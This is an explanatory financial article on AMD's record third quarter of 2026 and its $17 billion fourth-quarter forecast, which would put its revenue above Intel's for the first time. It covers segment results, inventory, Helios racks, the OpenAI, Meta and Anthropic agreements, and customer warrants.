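# AMD's $17 billion forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 and its expected lead over Intel in revenue

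## The two companies and the forecast

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Intel are American chip companies based in Santa Clara, California. They have competed for decades to supply the main processors for personal computers and servers. On November 3, 2026, AMD reported record third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion and forecast about $17 billion for the fourth quarter. Five days earlier, Intel had forecast $15 billion to $16 billion for the same quarter. If both forecasts hold, AMD's quarterly revenue will exceed Intel's for the first time. Most coverage of AMD's report is dated November 4 because the company released it after the US stock market closed.

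AMD would overtake Intel quickly. In 2025 Intel had revenue of $52.9 billion and AMD had $34.6 billion (AMD, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026 Intel was still $4.6 billion ahead, with $16.1 billion against $11.5 billion. AMD's $17 billion would be 27% more than its third-quarter revenue and 66% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Forecasts 66% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth on Data Center Demand* (2026). But AMD's overtaking Intel "hasn't happened yet", as Lilly (2026) noted in HotHardware's *AMD On Pace To Top Intel In Revenue For First Time*. Both companies will report fourth-quarter results in early 2027, and until then only two forecasts can be compared.

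### Who compared AMD with Intel

The comparison with Intel seems to have come from journalists. Dina (2026), in *AMD expects to outsell Intel for the first time* on the technology news site The Next Web, traced it to Anton Shilov's November 4 article for Tom's Hardware, *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time*. Shilov took AMD's forecast and added that it would put the company ahead of Intel "for the first time in history". On November 10, TechRadar attributed the comparison to AMD in the headline *AMD says it will outsell Intel for the first time*. The article itself credits AMD only with the forecast of $17 billion, plus or minus 3%, and TechRadar made the comparison with Intel itself.

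It is unclear whether AMD's executives mentioned Intel's revenue. *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (Blackwood, 2026) reproduces the statements that Lisa Su, the chief executive, and Jean Hu, the chief financial officer, gave with the results. The statements cover demand, new products and profitability, and neither names Intel. The trade magazine CRN's account of the call with analysts, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026), includes a comparison of the two companies, but it comes from Dominic Daninger of Nor-Tech, a Minnesota firm that builds computers with chips from both. A Chinese account, 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), lists the main topics of the call as limits on supply, the downturn in PCs and the accounting for customer warrants. None of these reporters quotes AMD claiming to be overtaking its oldest rival, which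 would have been news in itself, though they may have left out a passing remark.

### What the two companies sell

The rivalry between AMD and Intel developed around x86 processors. x86 is an instruction set, the list of basic operations that a processor can carry out. Software has to be translated into these operations to run. Intel introduced x86 in 1978, and AMD makes processors that run the same programs. A computer maker can therefore switch between the two companies without anyone rewriting the software, which has kept the competition unusually direct.

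A server CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose processor in a data center computer. It runs operating systems, databases, websites and a growing number of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. AMD's server CPUs are called EPYC, and Intel's are called Xeon. AMD code-names each EPYC generation after an Italian city. Turin is the fifth generation, and Venice, which began shipping in the third quarter, belongs to the sixth.

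An AI accelerator does a narrower job than a CPU, but much faster. Running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an accelerator performs thousands of those multiplications at once. Accelerators descend from graphics processors, or GPUs, and people in the industry still call them GPUs. AMD's accelerators are the Instinct line, and the MI450 series is the newest. An accelerator needs a CPU to feed it data and run the rest of the machine, so the two products can sell together even when different companies make them. According to Kovar, OpenAI chose EPYC Turin CPUs to work with the first accelerators it designed itself.

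AMD also sells a rack system, which is a complete data center server cabinet with processors, memory and networking already working together. The system, called Helios, combines Instinct MI450 accelerators with sixth-generation EPYC processors. AMD says Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle are running work on the first ones. Helion is a separate design for racks that can hold up to 144 Venice processors and no accelerators. Racks matter for a revenue comparison because a company that sells the whole cabinet can also bill for parts it bought from others, which can raise revenue faster than profit.

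The biggest difference between the companies is how their chips are made. AMD designs chips and pays other companies, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan, to manufacture them. Su told analysts that AMD was working with its suppliers to secure enough wafers (the silicon discs on which a factory prints chips), packaging, memory and other components. Intel also designs chips, but it runs its own factories. A chip-manufacturing business is called a foundry, whether it serves its own company or outside customers. When Intel (2026) reported its second quarter, chief executive Lip-Bu Tan named the "vast wafer foundry network" among the company's strengths, along with CPUs, custom chips and advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit.

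Owning factories has costs that don't show up in revenue. Intel has to pay for a plant whether or not it is full, while AMD pays only for the wafers it orders, so the two can earn very different profits on the same revenue. Owning plants also exposes Intel to accidents. TechRadar reports that Intel's fourth-quarter forecast includes a loss of roughly $300 million from an explosion at its plant in Kiryat Gat, Israel. AMD depends on its suppliers' plants and has to compete with their other customers for capacity. Intel's forecast of $15 billion to $16 billion covers only sales to outsiders, so payments from its product groups to its foundry don't affect the revenue comparison.

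The companies' products overlap less than their old rivalry suggests. AMD sells chips for game consoles and embedded chips for industrial and communications equipment, a business that came largely from its purchase of Xilinx. Most importantly, it sells Instinct accelerators, while Intel's own data center accelerator is not yet out. TechRadar concludes that AMD's expected lead owes more to accelerators than to competition in CPUs, which seems right. AMD could have more total revenue than Intel without outselling it in the products where they compete.

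### How a quarterly report works

Companies with shares on a US exchange publish their accounts every three months. On the day, they release a press release with tables and a set of slides, and hold a conference call on which executives read prepared remarks and then take analysts' questions. They also submit a formal filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator.

AMD's and Intel's fourth-quarter forecasts cover the same thirteen weeks, from September 27 to December 26, 2026, so they can be compared without adjusting for the calendar. AMD's third quarter ended on September 26. Its previous fiscal year ended on December 27, 2025, according to its *Financial Results* page, so a 52-week year ends on December 26, 2026. Intel's fiscal year ends on the last Saturday of December, which is the same day.

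Revenue is what a company bills for goods and services in a period, before any costs. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the products. AMD's was 54% in the second quarter of 2026, so 54 cents of each dollar of revenue remained for research, salaries, taxes and profit. Operating income is what remains after running costs as well, and net income is what remains after all costs, including taxes.

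AMD and Intel each report profit in two ways. GAAP results follow US accounting rules (generally accepted accounting principles), while non-GAAP results are the company's own adjusted version, without items such as stock pay. For the second quarter, AMD (2026) reported operating income of $2.0 billion under GAAP and $3.1 billion on a non-GAAP basis. Intel reported a GAAP loss of $2.16 a share for the same quarter and a non-GAAP profit of 42 cents a share. On its call for the third quarter of 2025, AMD said that it would refer mainly to non-GAAP figures and that its release showed how to get from one version to the other. Comparing one company's GAAP profit with the other's non-GAAP profit is not useful. This is mostly not a problem for revenue, because each company reports a single revenue figure and makes its adjustments further down the income statement.

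AMD's GAAP results include a large and unusual item for a customer warrant, which gives a customer the right to buy AMD shares at a set price if it meets agreed conditions, such as purchases. The warrant's value changes over time, and AMD has to record the change. It came to $1.1 billion in the third quarter, according to Blackwood, who advises reading the GAAP and adjusted results together.

AMD's free cash flow, the cash from its operations minus its spending on buildings and equipment, was $1.6 billion in the second quarter. That was 5.2% below what analysts expected, although most of AMD's other results beat expectations. S&P Global (2026) noted that AMD had spent $808 million on property and equipment, compared with an expected $309 million.

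A segment is a part of a company whose revenue and profit the company reports separately. AMD has three: Data Center, Client and Gaming, and Embedded. Client means PC processors, and Data Center includes both EPYC and Instinct. Intel has a segment called Data Center and AI. Each company decides what its segments include, so segments with similar names may contain quite different products.

Guidance is a company's published forecast of its next quarter. Intel gives a range, while AMD gives a figure with a margin. EconoTimes' *AMD Forecasts $17 Billion Quarter as Data-Center Growth Counters PC Slump* (2026) reports that AMD forecast $17 billion, plus or minus 3%, in its November 3 release. That is a range of $16.49 billion to $17.51 billion. The midpoints are $17.0 billion for AMD and $15.5 billion for Intel, so the expected lead is $1.5 billion, and even the bottom of AMD's range is above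 the top of Intel's. Both companies published their forecasts after the quarter had begun, and more than five of its thirteen weeks had passed when AMD published its figure.

Consensus is the average of analysts' forecasts, and reporters use it to judge whether a company "beat" or "missed" expectations. There is no official consensus, so the figure varies by source. For AMD's fourth quarter, Reuters gave an average of $16.23 billion and Bloomberg gave $16.3 billion. The difference is trivial here because AMD's $17 billion forecast is above both, but when a result is close to consensus, the choice of source can determine whether it is reported as a beat or a miss.

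### What evidence bears on the forecast

Only the fourth-quarter accounts can confirm AMD's expected lead over Intel. Accounts for earlier quarters show how fast each company was growing and in which segments. That makes the forecast more or less believable, but it can't show whether a rack due in December will ship that month.

Customers' purchases are more direct evidence on that question. If Meta is running Helios racks, the product exists and at least one customer wants it. But customers and suppliers tend to announce purchases as totals over several years, so it is hard to tell from an announcement how much AMD will bill before December 26.

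The companies' forecasts are the best information available about this quarter because the people who make them can see the orders. Those people also have reasons to choose a number they expect to beat. Readers can check their record by comparing each past forecast with the actual result.

Research firms such as Mercury Research estimate how many processors each company ships, and they put Intel's share of x86 processors at 65.9% in the second quarter of 2026. But a company can ship most of the processors and still have less revenue if its rival sells more expensive products. Past results can show that AMD's lead would be its first and how quickly the revenue gap closed, but they don't guarantee that the trend will continue in the next quarter.

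Before the two companies reported, analysts expected fourth-quarter revenue of about $17.05 billion from Intel and about $16.2 billion from AMD. The companies' own forecasts reversed that order, putting AMD ahead. Analysts' estimates and share prices reflect what outsiders expected, so they are useful for judging how surprising a forecast was, but much less useful for judging whether it will come true.

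## AMD's third-quarter accounts

AMD's forecast of $17 billion follows a third quarter that was the largest in its history. Between June 28 and September 26, 2026, its revenue was $13.377 billion, 45% more than a year earlier and 16% more than in the second quarter. The table compares these three quarters, in millions of dollars except for the margins and earnings per share. The latest figures are from Blackwood and the earlier ones are from AMD's releases, including AMD (2025) for the third quarter of 2025.

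| | Q3 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2025 | Change on the quarter | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13,377 | 11,536 | 9,246 | +16% | +45% |
| **GAAP** | | | | | |
| Gross margin | 54% | 54% | 52% | none | +2 points |
| Operating income | 2,832 | 1,990 | 1,270 | +42% | +123% |
| Net income | 2,428 | 2,297 | 1,243 | +6% | +95% |
| Earnings per share | $1.46 | $1.38 | $0.75 | +6% | +95% |
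| **Non-GAAP** | | | | | |
| Gross margin | 56% | 56% | 54% | none | +2 points |
| Operating income | 3,923 | 3,094 | 2,238 | +27% | +75% |
| Net income | 3,471 | 2,760 | 1,965 | +26% | +77% |
| Earnings per share | $2.09 | $1.66 | $1.20 | +26% | +74% |

Gross margin didn't change during the quarter, but operating income grew much faster than revenue because running costs such as research, marketing and administration fell as a share of revenue. On the non-GAAP measure, these costs were about 27 cents per dollar of revenue, down from 29 cents in the second quarter and 30 cents a year earlier. Hu, the chief financial officer, calls this "operating leverage". Designing a chip costs about the same whether AMD sells one million or two million, so a larger share of each extra sale is profit.

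GAAP operating income was $1.1 billion lower than the non-GAAP figure. The gap was about the same in the second quarter, when AMD attributed nearly all of it to $503 million of stock pay and $544 million of amortization, the gradual writing-off of technology and other assets from companies it had bought. Neither item uses cash in the quarter, and AMD leaves both out of the non-GAAP figure because it doesn't consider them part of its core performance. Stock pay is still a cost to shareholders, since each new share reduces the fraction of the company that existing shares represent. Even with these costs included, operating income more than doubled in a year.

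AMD's third-quarter GAAP net income was $2.428 billion, as in dpa-AFX's *Advanced Micro Devices Inc. Announces Advance In Q3 Profit* (2026). The $1.1 billion customer warrant charge held its rise from the second quarter to 6%. Some press reports instead give net income as $3.47 billion, which is the non-GAAP figure. IT之家's *AMD 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 61.08 亿美元，同比增长 116.29%* (2026) puts net income for the first three quarters at $6.108 billion. Subtracting the $3.680 billion AMD earned in the first half leaves $2.428 billion, which confirms the GAAP figure.

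AMD labels its quarterly statements "unaudited". An outside auditor examines a US company's full accounts once a year, testing samples of transactions and checking that assets exist. For a single quarter, the auditor only reviews the accounts, mainly by questioning managers and looking for figures that seem out of line. A review is less reassuring than an audit, but it is no reason to doubt that AMD's third-quarter revenue was close to $13.4 billion, because executives at listed companies are legally responsible for these figures and large later corrections to revenue are rare. Figures that depend on judgment, such as the value of unsold chips, are less certain. The accounts do not cover fourth-quarter sales.

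### Where the growth came from

AMD's revenue grew by $4.131 billion in a year, while its Data Center revenue grew by $4.205 billion. Combined revenue from the other businesses fell slightly because a decline in gaming outweighed growth in PC processors and embedded chips. Blackwood's figures cover Data Center, Client and Gaming, so Embedded revenue is calculated by subtracting those three from the total.

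| | Q3 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2025 | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center | 8,546 | 6,718 | 4,341 | +4,205 (+97%) |
| Client | 2,949 | 3,062 | 2,750 | +199 (+7%) |
| Gaming | 773 | 779 | 1,298 | −525 (−40%) |
| Embedded | 1,109 | 977 | 857 | +252 (+29%) |
| Total | 13,377 | 11,536 | 9,246 | +4,131 (+45%) |

Data Center also accounted for nearly all of the growth from the second quarter, contributing $1.828 billion of the $1.841 billion increase in revenue. The segment now brings in 64% of AMD's revenue, up from 47% a year earlier.

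Data Center revenue grew by 27% from the second quarter to the third, after growing by 16% the quarter before. Year-on-year growth slowed from 107% to 97%, but the 107% was measured against an unusually weak second quarter of 2025, when US export controls had just stopped AMD from selling its MI308 accelerators to China. Quarter-on-quarter growth avoids that problem and is the better guide to the forecast, which likewise depends on how much revenue AMD can add in three months.

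Data Center also produces most of AMD's profit. The segment's operating income was $2.882 billion, up from $2.103 billion in the second quarter and $1.074 billion a year earlier. Over the year, its operating margin, which is operating income as a share of revenue, rose from 25% to 34%, and each extra dollar of revenue came with about 43 cents of extra operating income. AMD records stock pay, amortization and some other costs separately, so every segment looks somewhat more profitable than it would with those costs included.

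Client and Gaming had revenue of $3.722 billion, 8% less than a year earlier, and its operating income fell by a third, from $867 million to $573 million. Client revenue rose by 7%, which Blackwood credits to Ryzen processors for laptops. Gaming revenue fell by 40%, but it had nearly tripled in the third quarter of 2025, helped by graphics cards and "semi-custom" chips, which AMD designs for a particular customer's product, such as a game console. Gaming revenue was almost unchanged from the second quarter of 2026, so the decline may be largely over.

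The PC business looks more worrying for the fourth quarter, and AMD can't expect much help from it in reaching $17 billion. Client revenue grew by 23% year on year in the second quarter, which S&P Global took in August as a sign that AMD's growth was spreading beyond data centers, but that growth narrowed again in the third quarter. According to Kovar, Su told analysts that PC sales to final buyers had slowed late in the quarter because memory and other components had become more expensive. AMD limited its own shipments to match, so that computer makers and shops wouldn't be left with unsold stock. It is planning for worldwide PC shipments to fall by at least 10% in 2027.

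Embedded revenue rose 29% to about $1.1 billion. It had been falling a year earlier, and AMD said in August that demand had strengthened in several of the industries that buy these chips. In recent quarters the profits of AMD's three segments have added up to within $30 million of its non-GAAP operating income. If they did so again, Embedded earned roughly $450 million, or about 40% of its revenue. That would be more than three quarters of Client and Gaming's profit, on less than a third of the revenue.

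### Why server CPU sales doubled

AMD doesn't publish separate revenue figures for its EPYC server CPUs and Instinct accelerators. On the call, Su said that sales of server CPUs to cloud companies and to other businesses had each more than doubled in a year. AMD had predicted growth of more than 80%. If so, the rest of the Data Center segment, which is mostly AI accelerators, must have grown more slowly than server CPUs, because the segment's total revenue rose by 97%.

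Nearly all of the third-quarter growth came from products that had been on sale for some time. The largest cloud companies installed large numbers of Turin processors, and Su said that cloud providers now offer more than 540 types of virtual server that run on them. Readers can check that number against the lists providers publish, but the lists don't show how many customers use each type. Computer makers' first systems with the newer Venice processors were not due until the fourth quarter, so Venice can't explain much of the growth.

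Su attributes the cloud sales mainly to AI agents, which she called "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud". The reasoning is plausible. An agent works in a loop. An AI model running on accelerators produces an instruction, such as to search files or test code, an ordinary CPU carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which produces the next instruction. A chatbot that answers a single question needs little CPU work beyond handling the request, but an agent may repeat the loop hundreds of times for one task and often needs its own virtual computer. If people use more agents, cloud companies will need more CPUs as well as more accelerators.

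AMD had already given this explanation in May, when its first-quarter release (AMD, 2026) quoted Su as saying that agents and inference, the running of trained AI models, were increasing demand for both CPUs and accelerators. Server sales then grew even faster than AMD had predicted. This suggests that AMD understands its market, but it is weak evidence about the cause, since sales could have beaten the prediction for other reasons.

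There are at least two other plausible reasons. One is that customers need CPUs to go with their accelerators. Su said that AMD had won large orders for these "head nodes" from several leading AI developers and cloud companies. OpenAI's choice of Turin to go with its own accelerators is an example. It is good evidence that AI spending leads to CPU sales, but customers would need these CPUs even if nobody used agents.

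The other reason is that customers may be switching to AMD. Sales to businesses outside the cloud also more than doubled, and Su said that dozens of companies in finance, communications, retail and healthcare had bought EPYC servers for the first time. Most presumably used Intel's processors before. A bank that replaces old Intel servers with AMD ones adds to AMD's revenue without needing more CPUs.

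Intel's results offer a way to tell these explanations apart. If agents are increasing the need for CPUs in general, Intel should also be selling more server processors, or at least running short of them. If AMD is mainly taking customers from Intel, its gains should come with losses at Intel. Figures from the cloud companies on how much of their CPU capacity agents use would be better evidence. AMD's account contains none, so the reason its server sales doubled is still much less well established than the doubling itself.

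Why customers are buying AMD's CPUs matters less for the fourth quarter than for later years. Cloud companies plan their purchases months ahead, so most of the CPUs AMD will deliver by December 26 are probably already on order. But AMD expects server CPU revenue to double in 2027, according to 东方财富网. That depends much more on whether demand from agents is real and lasting, because AMD can win each customer from Intel only once.

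### Cash and inventory

AMD's free cash flow fell to a little over half a billion dollars in its record third quarter of 2026, down almost two thirds from about $1.5 billion in both the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. That is about 4% of revenue, compared with 14% in the second quarter and 25% in the first. Since the first quarter of 2026, AMD's revenue has risen each quarter while its free cash flow has fallen.

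Much of the cash went into inventory, meaning materials, half-finished chips and finished products that AMD has not yet sold. Inventory reached $11.5 billion at the end of September, up from $8.5 billion at the end of June and $7.3 billion a year earlier. It had grown by only about half a billion dollars in the first six months of the year.

A company can report a large profit while its cash runs down because accounting rules often require it to record revenue and costs at different times from the related payments. Suppose AMD pays suppliers $1 million in August for the parts of a rack, delivers the rack in November and receives the customer's payment in January. In the third quarter its cash falls by $1 million, but its profit doesn't change, because the parts count as an asset until AMD sells them. In the fourth quarter it records the revenue, the cost and the profit, although the customer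 hasn't paid yet. A company preparing to sell much more of a new product than it sold of the old one has to buy parts for many units before it receives payment for the first.

AMD was doing this in the third quarter, as it prepared to produce Helios and Venice in much larger numbers. Advanced chips take months to make, so the company couldn't wait until the fourth quarter to order them. Payments to suppliers may also have contributed. The amount AMD owed its suppliers rose by $2.3 billion in the second quarter, which helped its cash flow at the time. Such bills usually come due within a few months, so AMD probably paid many of them in the third quarter.

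The inventory looks less excessive when measured against expected sales. At the third quarter's pace, $11.5 billion of stock would last about 24 weeks, compared with about 21 weeks both in June and a year earlier. This calculation uses the cost of the products sold, not their price, because inventory is valued at cost. If AMD reaches $17 billion in the fourth quarter with a similar gross margin, the same stock would last about 19 weeks. AMD therefore holds roughly the stock it would need if it expected to meet its forecast. This is somewhat better evidence than the forecast alone, because AMD has spent money on the stock.

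A single quarter of weak cash flow is not alarming for a company in AMD's position. A balance sheet covers one day, and a few large shipments or payments a week later could change it a lot. AMD still generated more than $4.6 billion of free cash flow in the first nine months of 2026, up from $3.4 billion in the same period of 2025. At the end of June it had $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments, against $3.2 billion of debt. But in August S&P Global pointed to a gap between AMD's earnings and its cash, and that gap has since widened. *AMD's data center surge shifts growth toward AI systems* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the company's next test as turning its growth in AI systems and server processors into cash without giving up its profit margins.

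AMD could have to write down inventory if customers take less than it has prepared for. Accounting rules require a company to reduce the value of stock it can no longer sell for its full cost, and to record the difference as a loss. AMD recorded $800 million of charges in the second quarter of 2025, when US export controls left it with MI308 accelerators and related commitments meant for China. Its non-GAAP gross margin fell to 43%, when it would otherwise have been about 54%, and Data Center made an operating loss of $155 million. Those charges resulted from a government decision rather than a lack of demand, but chips left unsold because of weak demand would also have to be written down. A 10% reduction in the value of today's inventory would be a charge of about $1.15 billion, or roughly 40% of AMD's GAAP operating income in the third quarter.

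How likely that is depends on what the inventory contains, which can't be determined from the total. AMD can usually find another buyer for server processors. Accelerators lose value faster, because a better generation tends to follow within a year or two. Some of the stock may be PC processors that AMD held back when PC sales slowed, and these wouldn't help it meet the fourth-quarter forecast. Su responded to worries about the accelerators by saying that AMD plans deliveries jointly with its customers. "We know where the GPUs are going," she told analysts, down to the individual data centers. If so, a customer is more likely to take its chips late than to refuse them. A delay of a few weeks would cost AMD little in the long run, but a rack delivered in January instead of December would still be in inventory when the quarter ended, and its revenue would count toward 2027.

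## Where AMD expects the extra revenue to come from

To reach $17 billion, AMD needs to add $3.6 billion of revenue in the fourth quarter, twice what it added in the third. Almost all of the increase has to come from data centers, and at least half from AI accelerators.

### How the $17 billion adds up

AMD's forecast doesn't give a dollar figure for each segment, but its executives described the make-up in general terms. In 东方财富网's account of the November 3 call, Su said that Data Center revenue would grow faster in the fourth quarter than in the third, and would more than double for 2026 as a whole. According to the same account, AMD expects revenue from its data center AI business, which is mostly accelerators, to overtake revenue from its server CPUs in the fourth quarter.

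These statements allow a rough breakdown of the $17 billion forecast. The Client and Gaming segment and the Embedded segment together had revenue of $4.8 billion in the third quarter. If they repeat that in the fourth, Data Center has to reach about $12.2 billion. Accelerators have to bring in more than half of that, or at least $6.1 billion, to overtake server CPUs as AMD expects. If they overtake server CPUs only in the fourth quarter, they brought in at most half of Data Center revenue in the third, which is the basis for the third-quarter split in the table (in billions of dollars).

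| | Q3 2026 | Q4 2026 (implied) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center | 8.5 | 12.2 | +3.6 |
| AI accelerators | at most 4.3 | at least 6.1 | at least +1.8 |
| Server CPUs | at least 4.3 | at most 6.1 | at most +1.8 |
| Client and Gaming | 3.7 | 3.7 | none |
| Embedded | 1.1 | 1.1 | none |
| Total | 13.4 | 17.0 | +3.6 |

The Data Center figure is consistent with Su's statement that the segment's revenue would more than double in 2026. The segment had revenue of $16.6 billion in 2025, according to AMD, so it has to pass $33.2 billion in 2026. It had brought in about $21.0 billion by the end of September, which leaves at least $12.2 billion for the fourth quarter. The match suggests that the breakdown is close to AMD's own plan, but it doesn't make the plan more likely to succeed, since both statements presumably come from the same internal forecast.

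The breakdown is least certain for PCs. Kovar reports that Su expected PC sales in the second half of the year to be weaker than usual for the season. If Client and Gaming revenue fell by 10% from the third quarter, Data Center would need to bring in about $12.5 billion for AMD to meet its forecast. The table also leaves out the segment's smaller products, and it is unclear how AMD divides the revenue from a Helios rack, which contains both kinds of chip.

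Even so, the table shows that AMD's expected lead over Intel depends on accelerators. Without them, AMD's fourth-quarter revenue would be less than $11 billion, while Intel expects at least $15 billion. If accelerator revenue stayed at its third-quarter level and everything else went as AMD expects, AMD's revenue would be at most $15.2 billion, slightly below the midpoint of Intel's forecast.

To meet its forecast, AMD also needs Data Center revenue to grow much faster than it has so far this year. It has to rise by about 42% from the third quarter to the fourth, compared with 27% from the second to the third. In August, Hu expected Data Center sales growth to accelerate in the second half of the year (AMD, 2026), and it did in the third quarter.

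Server CPUs could supply up to half of the increase. Cloud companies are installing Venice processors this quarter, although they don't plan to offer virtual servers that run on them until early 2027. That delay need not hold up AMD's revenue, because AMD sells the processors to the cloud companies before customers rent the servers. Server makers have committed to more than 240 Venice designs, 20% more than for Turin. The number of designs shows how widely the chip will be available but is a poor guide to how many chips AMD will sell by December 26. The first Helion racks are also due this quarter.

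AMD has agreed to buy Taalas, which makes chips for running AI models quickly, and World Labs, which develops models of the physical world. It expects both purchases to close by the end of the year, which should be too late to add much to fourth-quarter revenue.

### Helios and its first customers

Most of the new accelerator revenue should come from Helios. Each rack connects 72 MI455X accelerators, the MI450-series model for large AI systems, and uses Venice processors to run the rest of the machine. The largest AI models don't fit on one accelerator, so their speed depends partly on how fast the accelerators can exchange data. Nvidia, which leads the accelerator market, already sells complete racks for this reason, and Helios lets AMD compete for the same orders.

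AMD has kept to its timetable so far. In July, it said that Helios was in full production and would start shipping by the end of the third quarter (The Straits Times, *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*, 2026). Su has since told analysts that volume shipments of the MI455X began in that quarter, and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle quickly brought their first racks online. This largely settles whether the product works. But those first racks could be very small orders, and AMD hasn't said how many racks each customer has.

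Accounts of Meta's progress differ slightly. Dina (2026), in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*, quoted Su in late October as saying that Helios was "now running at Meta". A week later, 박 (2026), in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"*, cited a Reuters report that Meta was testing early systems. Both could be true, since a company can test a rack by running real work on it. But the difference could affect when AMD records the revenue, because some contracts let a customer test equipment before accepting it, and the seller may have to wait for that acceptance.

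According to Kovar, Su predicted that customers would install many more Helios racks this quarter, once server makers such as Dell and Supermicro begin delivering them. She also said production of Helios, the MI450 series and Venice was still at an early stage. The forecast seems most at risk here, because a rack contains far more parts than a single accelerator, and a shortage of any of them can delay the whole system. AMD also has little experience making racks in such numbers.

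Software has been another obstacle for AMD, because most AI developers wrote their programs for Nvidia's chips. ROCm, AMD's software for running AI models on its accelerators, is now in its tenth version, which starts large groups of accelerators faster and handles failures better. Su said that one Anthropic engineer, using the company's AI model Claude, got Anthropic's latest model running on a rack of older MI355X accelerators in a weekend. If that is typical, moving to AMD now takes much less work than it used to. But this is only one example, from a company in which AMD has agreed to invest.

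### The supply agreements

AMD has signed three very large accelerator agreements since October 2025. They are measured by the electrical power the finished systems will use, in gigawatts. Customers plan this way because electricity and buildings are often harder to get than chips.

| Customer | Signed | Size | First deliveries | Shares involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Up to 6 gigawatts | Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI can earn up to 160 million AMD shares |
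| Meta | February 2026 | Up to 6 gigawatts | Third quarter of 2026 | Meta can earn up to 160 million AMD shares, and AMD is investing $1 billion in Meta |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | 2 gigawatts | First gigawatt due in the first half of 2027 | AMD can invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic |

The OpenAI and Meta terms are from International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026), and the Anthropic terms are from James's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (2026). The Anthropic agreement covers Helios racks and Venice processors as well as accelerators, according to Lilly's *AMD And Anthropic Strike Huge 2-Gigawatt MI450 Chip Deal* (2026).

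"Up to 6 gigawatts" is a maximum rather than a firm order. OpenAI and Meta earn their shares as they buy, so a customer that buys less receives fewer shares. Whether it would also owe AMD money depends on the purchase terms. Deliveries planned for this quarter are probably much more certain than the totals, because AMD has to order parts months in advance and wouldn't want to do so based only on an announcement.

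The agreements also differ in how much they can add to fourth-quarter revenue. Anthropic already runs Helios, but its first full gigawatt is due in 2027, so it may account for little of the $17 billion. OpenAI and Meta matter more to the quarter's revenue. The Straits Times reported in July that OpenAI planned to use Helios on a very large scale and deploy it faster through 2027. AMD hasn't said how much hardware OpenAI or Meta will receive by December 26.

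### How a customer warrant works

The warrants AMD gave OpenAI and Meta are a kind of discount. They let the two customers buy AMD shares for one cent each, and the shares vest, or become available, in batches. Each batch vests only if the customer reaches a purchase target, AMD's share price reaches a set level, and the parties meet technical and commercial conditions.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a customer pays AMD $1,000 in cash for accelerators and earns one AMD share for the purchase. The share was worth $200 when the two companies signed the agreement. US accounting rules generally treat shares given to a customer as a price cut, so AMD records about $800 of revenue.

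Now suppose the share is worth $480 by the time the customer earns it, $280 more than AMD expected when it signed. Under the same rules, the extra $280 does not reduce revenue, and AMD records it as a loss elsewhere in its accounts. If the share price had fallen, AMD would have recorded a gain.

A warrant can reduce reported revenue, but the $1.097 billion charge that AMD recorded in the third quarter didn't, because it was a change in the value of the warrants, like the $280 in the example. The charge doesn't seem to have reduced operating income either, since the gap between AMD's GAAP and non-GAAP operating income was about $1.1 billion in both the third quarter and the second, when there was no such charge. It reduced GAAP net income by 66 cents a share before tax effects and used no cash.

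*AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that AMD recorded the charge now because it has begun delivering under the agreements. Similar items are likely in later quarters. As deliveries continue, AMD will have to account for more of the promised shares, and a given move in its share price will have a larger effect on its profit. That makes fourth-quarter GAAP profit hard to predict. Revenue is easier to predict because AMD presumably allowed for any price cut from the warrants in its $17 billion forecast, which can be compared with Intel's forecast without further adjustment.

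The warrants could still be very expensive for AMD's shareholders. International Business Times calculated that all 320 million shares would be worth about $155 billion at the November 3 closing price of about $484. That is roughly three times the revenue AMD expects for all of 2026. OpenAI and Meta would pay $3.2 million for the shares and together own about 16% of the company.

Neither customer had earned any shares by September 26. Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares* reports that AMD's share price at one point passed $600, a key threshold in Meta's warrant. But the warrant has other conditions, so a high share price alone isn't enough for Meta to collect its shares.

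The warrants make these purchases weaker evidence of demand. A customer that receives valuable shares with its order may buy more accelerators than it would at full price, or choose AMD's over a better product. Fourth-quarter revenue would still be real, because customers pay for the accelerators in cash. But high sales to OpenAI and Meta wouldn't prove that other companies want to buy Helios without receiving shares.

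### AMD's investments in its customers

AMD is also investing in its customers. In late October it agreed to invest $1 billion in new Meta shares, after Nvidia agreed to invest $3 billion. Lilly reports in *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta* (2026) that AMD and Meta are simultaneously expanding Meta's use of EPYC processors, Helios racks and Instinct accelerators. Wheatley reports in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (2026) that AMD committed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic. James and Lilly describe the amount as "up to" $5 billion, so AMD may invest less.

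AMD may be paying for its own sales. If it gives Meta $1 billion for shares and Meta spends that money on Helios racks, AMD's revenue rises by $1 billion although no money has come in from outside. Lucent, Nortel and other makers of telephone equipment did something similar in the late 1990s, when they lent customers money to buy their products. Many of those customers later failed, and the manufacturers lost both the loans and the future sales.

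AMD's $1 billion investment in Meta is a weak reason to doubt the fourth-quarter forecast. Meta's capital spending exceeded $70 billion in 2025, so it hardly needs AMD's money to buy accelerators. AMD also receives Meta shares that it can sell, which makes the investment safer than a loan to a struggling customer. Even if Meta spent the entire $1 billion before December 26 on AMD products it would not otherwise have bought, AMD's forecast without those sales would be $16 billion, still $500 million above the midpoint of Intel's forecast.

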